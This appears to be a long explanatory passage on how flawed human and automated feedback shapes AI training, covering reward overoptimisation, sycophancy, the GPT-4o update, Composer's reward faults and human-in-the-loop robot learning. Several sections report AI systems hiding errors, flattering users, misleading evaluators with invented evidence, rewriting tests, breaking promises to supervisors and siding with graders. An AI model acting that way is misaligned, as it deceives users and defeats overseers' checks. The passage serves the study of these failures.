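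Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are bad but get a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. An answer picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 answers, the chance of keeping a bad one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 it is over 99%, even though the reward model's average accuracy hasn't changed.

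*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with a "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from the gold model's judgments, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting behaviour, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Quality rises until log d = α/β − 1 and then declines. When d reaches e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, quality has fallen back to its starting level.

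Engineers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour, so its main use may be to stop the policy sooner. Larger policies over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that skip the reward model and train a policy directly on comparisons, and the same formula fitted it well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended this work to include the amount of preference data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

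All three studies treat the source of the judgments, a gold model or GPT-4, as correct. They therefore measure errors introduced between the labeller and the trained policy, which more comparisons can reduce. But a reward model that perfectly predicted people's approval of agents A and B would still score B higher.

### Misleading appearances

An agent can most easily earn undeserved approval by looking successful from the labeller's viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared video clips of its attempts, and the hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth.

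Software agents can create the same problem with text. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs a graphics card driver and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who sees no error has to guess whether the installation worked. If the user is optimistic, the agent gets more reward for a hidden failure than for a visible one, so it learns to hide its errors.

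Lang and colleagues modelled a labeller who compares attempts by their expected value, given what the labeller can see. They assumed unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the labeller. They proved that if training produces a policy that looks best to the labeller but isn't, the policy must have at least one of two faults. The first, which they call deceptive inflation, is making its results look better than they are. The second, which they call overjustification, is giving up some real value to make a good impression, for instance by filling the screen with needlessly long logs.

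A labeller who knows how often an agent only appears to succeed can correct for this. If agent B appears to succeed in 80 of 100 attempts but really succeeds in 60, each apparent success should count as 0.75 of a success. This lowers B's score from 80 to 60, below agent A's 70. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves. Real labellers rarely know this, and the right correction changes as the policy learns.

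### Agreement and flattery

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had picked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. However, no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

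Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote several replies to a user who believed each one. They compared the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 candidates.

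Stronger optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, it repeated users' mistakes more often and gave biased feedback on their work more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

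*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how the same kind of training can push in both directions. In its idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false claim 10% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. Agreement then gets log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 more reward under the Bradley-Terry formula. With optimisation strength β = 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so the assistant agrees 45% of the time. With β = 20, it agrees 86% of the time. If labellers prefer correction by the same margin, training with β = 10 reduces agreement from 10% to about 1.5%. A slight bias can therefore have a large effect, but its direction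 matters more than its size. Rare answers with extreme rewards can also reverse the effect when optimisation is strong.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the bias favours agreement by adding user pressure, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on these questions and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts.

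Agreement isn't always a mistake, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took the validity of the user's claim into account. They examined three sets of human comparisons. For HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using chatbots, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. A language model rated how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

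| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is reasonable, so people don't simply prefer flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters also strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more because they hold the misconceptions in those questions. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, though the three data sets also differ in many other ways.

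Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of sycophancy that don't involve human labels. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model with an automated judge. Telling the judge to reward values such as supportiveness led to about three points more inappropriate agreement than telling it to play them down. An assistant may therefore be sycophantic even if its labellers didn't want flattery.

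### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The company believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

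The users who pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed being flattered had not necessarily made an error. If the button records whether someone liked an answer, they used it correctly. The mistake was to treat a thumbs-up as a measure of how good the answer was for the user. Some users may also have misjudged the advice itself, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how often that happened.

OpenAI decided to release the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model, and the company gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to detect a problem with them.

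### Persuasive wrong answers

An agent can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right, and the students could run their own tests on the programs.

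The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote two or three simple tests. The results of this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

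After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct:

| Source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

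The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing its errors were. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, which the programs had become better at passing. One program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while an earlier program that passed 58.3% of the full set failed the student's first test.

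The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't careless. In the reading task, though, people had little chance to catch errors, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught more.

Giving people more time only when collecting the training data would probably not be enough. People with no time limit judged the arguments, yet the model trained on their judgments still became more misleading. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than optimisation alone, caused the problem.

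The models in this study had seven billion parameters and are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the conditions that produced those figures still exist wherever people don't have enough time to check an answer.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor, whose Tab model learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, also trains a coding agent called Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Composer edits files and runs commands, and Cursor's software records how users respond. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version for faults before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training.

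In a controlled test with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Training also exposed two faults in the reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or uses a terminal. Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer then started to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these never brought a negative reward. When training lowers the probability of the failures it penalises, the probability of other outputs rises. Failures that the software discards can therefore become more common without ever earning a reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

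The second fault let Composer avoid penalties by asking questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so on a risky task it could ask the user to clarify the request instead of editing. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward.

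Both faults were in the rules that turned users' reactions into numbers, and neither required users to make a mistake. Someone annoyed by a broken tool call could have judged it correctly, but the company's software discarded the evidence. Someone who answered an unnecessary question hadn't judged an edit at all, yet the reward was higher than for a bad edit.

Users' own errors could enter training through the edits they keep, since people may keep a bug they haven't noticed. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That should hold for a program that crashes immediately, but less so for a security hole that nobody discovers for a year.

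The share of edits that people keep can also rise without any edit getting better. Suppose people keep 95% of 80 safe edits and half of 20 risky ones, which is 86 of 100 in total. If the agent stops making the risky edits, the share rises to 95%, but people keep 76 edits instead of 86. We don't know whether this contributed to the reported 2.28%, because the published comparison doesn't include the number of edits.

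### Models that side with their grader

A policy can pick up a labeller's blind spots one at a time, as Composer did with the faults in its reward. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which could exploit errors that never came up in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a policy that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

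Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its automated grader when the grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and the leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but gave no examples of a model acting on it. If the first copy was then more willing than the second to finish tasks by any means, the model was following the grader.

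They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
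|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The grader's supposed preference had a much larger effect on the later version of the model. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the same run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

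Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by rewriting the tests also responded more to the grader's preferences. When the documents reversed the grader's preference on a point of style, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its behaviour toward that preference by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86 points. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by 2 points, and a version of it that had learned to cheat shifted by 15.

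These graders were programs, so the experiments don't show that models learn to exploit human labellers in the same way. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. o3 dates from 2025, but there are signs of the same tendency in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. This happened even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

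### Are predictable errors fatal or merely costly?

AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people who rate an AI make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings accurately must learn these errors too, and more ratings only help it learn them better. If the system then searches for the highest possible rating, it will find the cases where people are most badly wrong. He concluded that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized the ratings would kill the people who gave them.

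One reply is that neural networks tolerate many wrong labels, so modest errors by raters should reduce performance only modestly. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even if each correct label comes with twenty random ones. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, an image of a 4 gets three labels of "4" and two of every other digit. The correct label is still the most common, so the network can learn it.

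The reply depends on the errors being scattered rather than all pointing the same way, as they do when drone pilots habitually steer too far. In the same example, suppose people often mistake a 4 for a 9, so that two of the wrong labels change from other digits to "9". The image now has three labels of "4" and four of "9", and a network that learns the labels well will call it a 9, even though the proportion of wrong labels hasn't changed.

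Training an agent also differs from training a network to recognise digits because the agent affects which situations it encounters. The digit network doesn't choose its images, so if it copies labels that are wrong for 1% of them, it will be wrong about 1% of the time. An agent trained on a reward that is mistaken in 1% of situations can steer towards those situations, as best-of-N sampling does.

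Defenders of human feedback answer that a language model starts out imitating human text, and that training on ratings usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Threatening or bribing a labeller would be a large change, so training is unlikely to produce it. Shapira and colleagues' theory supports part of this argument. In their model, the change in a behaviour is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is how often it occurred before training, so a behaviour that almost never occurred grows little unless its reward is very high. But flattery and confident mistakes are common in human writing, so staying close to the starting behaviour protects much less against them. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading under a standard training method.

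The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems exploit errors more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that larger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. Højmark and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader, so the amount of this training may matter more than model size.

The optimistic view fits best when people are right more often than wrong about every kind of behaviour the agent can reach, training stops before it has searched very far, and someone can check the results without relying on the same ratings. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when checking takes a lot of work, people all miss the same failures, and hiding a failure is easier for the agent than avoiding it. None of the experiments tests anything close to the perfect optimiser he describes, so they can't settle whether the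 result would be fatal. The cases developers have reported, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's broken tool calls, are also a biased sample, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed.

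## What can human labels teach an agent, and what can they not?

People can teach an agent to do things they can't do themselves by judging its behaviour, as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Demonstrations alone seldom achieve this, because an agent that copies people usually ends up about as good as they are. An agent also can't tell from labels alone which of a person's choices were mistakes.

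### When a copy beats the original

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that imitation learning generally does not aim to outperform the expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit in *Transcendence*. If several people label the same situations and a policy learns to match their choices perfectly, its probability of taking any action is the average of theirs. Its expected reward is therefore the average of their rewards, which can't be higher than the best person's.

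A policy can beat this limit by favouring the most common choices instead of reproducing all of them. Many models have a setting for this, the temperature τ, which raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If people choose three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a temperature of 0.25 changes these figures to 87%, 11% and 2%. At a temperature near zero, the policy always takes the most common action, as if the people had voted.

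Taking the most common label removes random mistakes. Suppose a pilot picks the right one of four manoeuvres 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A policy that copies the pilot's choices at the same rates is also right 70% of the time, but a policy that always makes the pilot's most common choice is right every time.

Voting can also combine different people's strengths. Suppose one chess player knows openings, another knows endgames, and each picks at random among four moves, one of them right, in the phase they don't know. If the two phases are equally common, each player is right 62.5% of the time, and so is a policy that chooses each move as often as they do. But in every position, the right move gets 62.5% of their choices and each wrong move gets 12.5%, so a policy that always takes the most common move is always right.

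Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably those where a blunder would decide the game. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. A vote also preserves any mistake that most players make.

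In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a third possibility, that a model generalises from several experts' skills to cases none of them covers. Removing random slips can work with one person's data, but the other two routes need data from several people. Voting is harder with continuous actions, because people rarely give exactly the same command twice. Averaging their commands removes random errors, but steers the drone into the tree when half the pilots pass on each side.

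### Recognising what you can't perform

In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing which of two clips looked more like one. They could not have controlled the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip themselves. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) says the idea that evaluating work should be easier than producing it is a common theme in attempts to supervise AI on hard tasks.

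Judging can teach more than showing because the agent does the searching. Suppose its attempts vary in quality along a bell curve. The best of 100 attempts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the labeller's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with the true quality, then

average gain from picking the top-scored attempt ≈ 2.5 × r standard deviations

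With r = 0.5, the chosen attempt is 1.25 standard deviations better than average. Training makes such attempts more common, so the next hundred are better on average. The formula doesn't include the labeller's own ability to do the task, which fits Luo, Dong and colleagues' finding that a weak performer who judges well can still train a good policy.

Labels can reinforce better behavior only if the agent sometimes does better than usual. If people only mark success or failure, and the agent succeeds by chance once in 10,000 attempts, it will need about 10,000 attempts to get its first reward. On a real robot, that could take weeks. Comparisons help because people can prefer one failure to another, and demonstrations help because they show the agent roughly how to succeed.

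### Robots that practise under supervision

The systems with the strongest results on real robots combine demonstrations, human takeovers and practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an influential system of this kind. It typically starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises when the task is complete. The robot then practises, with a reward only for completing the task, and a person can take over using a hand controller. Each round of training draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from practice.

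Robots learned to insert memory cards, assemble a car dashboard, whip a block out of a Jenga tower and fit a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, but the timing belt took six. The resulting policies succeeded in every test attempt, compared with an average of 49.7% for policies that imitated people. On most tasks, the imitating policies had about as many demonstrations and corrections to learn from as the others, so the difference came mainly from how the software used them.

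Without people's corrections, the robot's success at inserting a memory card fell from 100% to 48%, and it never learned to assemble the dashboard. It still learned to flip an object in a pan, a quick movement that a person can hardly correct halfway through.

The trained policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. Nobody had to demonstrate the faster movements, because discounting makes earlier success worth more. With a discount of 1% per step, success after 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, but success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. Imitation training offers no such reward for skipping a demonstrator's pauses. Luo, Xu and colleagues call the speed superhuman, but they compared it with policies trained on human data, not with people at the controls.

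Later work found tasks too hard for HIL-SERL. In *Res-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL was the fastest method on three insertion tasks but never succeeded at two tasks with cables. A method that used takeovers to improve a pretrained policy had high success rates on all five tasks. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) raised average success on five other tasks from 58.0% to 82.5% by using preferences to correct whole segments of behaviour. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%.

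Some of these successors try to learn less from the worst human corrections. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over a humanoid robot often hesitate or make mistakes, and it trains a value function to pick out what is worth learning. *BEE* (2026) measures how consistent the corrections are in each dimension of movement. If people always raise the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways by varying amounts, the policy has to follow the corrections closely only in height.

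Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, applied the same combination to much longer tasks. After practice, their robots completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour, with about half as many failures. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the difficult laundry. Amin and colleagues note that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, since even an expert who takes over can do little about subtle qualities such as overall speed.

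Verdicts on the outcome could improve those qualities. On T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections for two rounds of 300 attempts each, and then folded 50% more items per hour. In another test, the robot often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

A more recent method from the company can be compared directly with human operators. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained model for the easy parts of a task and trains a small network to improve the hardest few seconds. The large model gives the small network a compressed summary of its observations and a suggested chunk of actions. The small network adjusts the suggestion, and training penalises it for straying too far from the suggestion. People label each attempt as a success or failure,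 take over when they choose, and decide when the small network should start.

This made the hardest phase up to three times faster, using between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data per task. On a difficult screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, the trained robot got through this phase faster than any of the expert operators' demonstrations in half of its attempts. If the connector caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it slightly, which no demonstrator had done. A policy that imitated people's corrections had a similar success rate but gained much less speed.

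Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches the company's specialised robots, partly by training on their practice data. Labels for the speed and quality of each recording let the model learn from poor attempts without treating them as examples of good work. The model also folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. Its success rate matched that of expert operators who averaged 375 hours' experience on other robots but were using this one for the first time.

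| System | Compared with | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues) | Policies that imitate people | 100% against 49.7% | 5.4 seconds against 9.6 |
| π∗0.6 (Amin and colleagues) | The same model before practice | About half as many failures on the hardest tasks | More than twice as many completed per hour on the hardest tasks |
| RL Token (Xu and colleagues) | Expert operators, hardest phase of plugging in a cable | Not compared | Half of attempts faster than every demonstration |
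| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Expert operators new to the robot, folding shirts | About equal | Not compared |

Robots can therefore outperform the people who taught them, but studies have directly compared them with human operators on only a few tasks, and their clearest advantage is speed. A person can also easily check the result of each of these tasks, such as whether a plug is in its socket.

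### Correcting for known errors

When people do misjudge results, engineers can correct for it if they know how often it happens. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of failures that labellers accept, and b the false-negative rate, the share of successes that they reject. If the agent really succeeds with probability p, the labellers will record success at a rate of

recorded rate = a + (1 − a − b) × p

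Solving for p gives

p = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

The same formula works for a single verdict if we replace the recorded rate with 1 for "success" and 0 for "failure". If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a verdict of success gives a reward of 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a verdict of failure gives −0.2 / 0.7 ≈ −0.29. On average, a real success then receives 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 and a real failure receives 0.

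The correction works only if a + b is below 1, and it magnifies random variation when the sum is close to 1. With a + b = 0.9 instead of 0.3, engineers need roughly 50 times as many verdicts to measure the agent's success with the same precision.

Engineers also need the right error rates for each kind of behaviour. In the earlier example, agent B was worse than agent A but got 80% approval to A's 70%, because labellers missed half of B's failures. With B's own false-positive rate of 0.5, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 60%, which is correct. But across both agents, labellers accepted 20 of 70 failures, or 29%. If engineers use that average for both, the formula gives 58% for A and 72% for B, so B still scores higher. Applying the same pair of error rates to both agents only shifts and stretches their scores, so it never changes their order.

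Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train agents that operate a computer. A vision-language model took the labeller's place, judging from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the model's error rates against trusted labels. They then trained a separate agent for each operating system:

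| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Uncorrected verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on OSWorld. The gain is somewhat surprising, because each agent had a single pair of error rates, so the correction could not change which behaviour scored best on average. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that the scale of the rewards can affect how stably an agent learns. That may explain part of the gain.

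Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the error rates may drift as the agent improves, because it reaches different screens. They did not measure this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed, 40 fail obviously and 10 fail subtly. If the evaluator catches every obvious failure but accepts half of the subtle ones, its false-positive rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%.

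Training gets rid of obvious failures first, because they are never rewarded. Suppose 85 attempts now succeed, 5 fail obviously and 10 fail subtly. If labelers wrongly approve 5 of the 15 failures, the false-positive rate is now 33%. Engineers who still assume a rate of 10% will estimate the agent's success at 89%. If the agent then learns to make all its subtle failures look convincing, their estimate will rise to 94%, while the real figure is still 85%.

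Engineers can limit the drift by remeasuring the error rates on the latest agent's attempts, separately for each type of task. This requires trusted labels for exactly the subtle failures that the usual evaluator gets wrong.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer, but for many tasks the only evidence of what people want is what they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they err. Suppose a pilot always passes trees on the left. Two explanations fit every flight:

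- The pilot prefers the left and always picks the side they like best.
- The pilot prefers the right and always picks the side they like least.

Watching more flights won't help, because both explanations predict the same ones. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't settle it either, since "pick the worst" is about as simple a rule as "pick the best". The same ambiguity exists in comparisons if we add a number k to the Bradley-Terry formula for how reliably people choose:

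P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (R(A) − R(B))))

Reversing the signs of k and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no set of comparisons can distinguish people who tend to choose what they like from people with the opposite tastes who tend to choose what they dislike.

A pilot's label can reflect a preference or a mistake, and the label alone may not show which. If a pilot labels a situation with a turn of 30° when 20° would clear the tree, they may want a wide safety margin or they may habitually turn too far. An agent should copy the 30° turn only if the pilot wanted the margin.

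Engineers can choose between such explanations only by assuming something about people that behaviour can't confirm. When they use the usual Bradley-Terry formula, they assume that k is positive, which means that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Schrum and colleagues assumed that a path planner's route was the right answer, which let them measure each person's steering habits. Engineers could also assume that no pilot wants to hit a tree, measure errors in situations where avoiding a tree determines the right action, and assume that people make similar errors elsewhere. These assumptions may be reasonable, but collecting more labels won't show whether they are wrong.

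Assumptions about what labellers believed when they gave their feedback are also useful. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If engineers know that the labeller thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the praise as evidence that grasping is good, instead of rewarding the hand for hovering in front of the camera.

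In the theory of Lang and Forré, a labeller judges an attempt by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it moved smoothly. The score adds up what each feature is worth to the labeller, weighted by how strongly they believe it was present. If they give 5 points to an attempt they think was a grasp but not smooth, and 7 to one they think was both, then a grasp must be worth 5 and smoothness 2. But if they think every attempt had either both features or neither, a score of 7 could also mean that a grasp is worth 2 and smoothness 5. Lang and Forré proved that this ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

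The method requires engineers to know which features matter to the labeller and what the labeller believed about each attempt. Lang and Forré show that a rougher model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. They have not yet tested this proposal in experiments on human labellers.

Instead of modelling a person's beliefs, software can test how they respond to new evidence. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who keeps choosing among several options, say different coding assistants, and learns from the results which works best. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user recognises a real success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an assistant really succeeds at a rate of m, the user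 will see it succeed at a rate of

perceived rate = v + (u − v) × m

This is the same formula as for mistaken labels, with v as the false-positive rate and 1 − u as the false-negative rate. A user who notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes will think that an assistant that succeeds 50% of the time succeeds 75% of the time, and will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose assistant does succeed 75% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the two users' choices can do no better than guess which user is biased.

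Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Someone who is sure an assistant works well is more likely to explain away its failures. The observer can test for this by making the assistant fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the assistant, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep using it. Biechy and colleagues proved that, if the user starts out confident enough, a long enough run of failures lets the observer tell the two users apart as accurately as desired.

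The test can miss a fixed bias. Someone who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will judge forced failures just as anyone else would. The proof also depends on a particular rule for how people choose, and sabotaging someone's work is a drastic way to learn about their biases. Still, the proof shows that engineers can sometimes learn more from a few well-chosen tests than from any amount of ordinary use.

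### When a labeller can't see why an action is good

Even a labeller with clear preferences and no biases can't reward a good action without seeing why it's good. Suppose a software agent spends ten extra steps replacing a library that has a security hole. If the labeller doesn't know about the hole, the steps look like a waste of time. If the agent tries the task both with and without the replacement, the labeller will prefer the attempt without it, and training will make the careful behaviour rarer. r is then negative in the formula for choosing the best of 100 attempts, so selection makes the agent worse.

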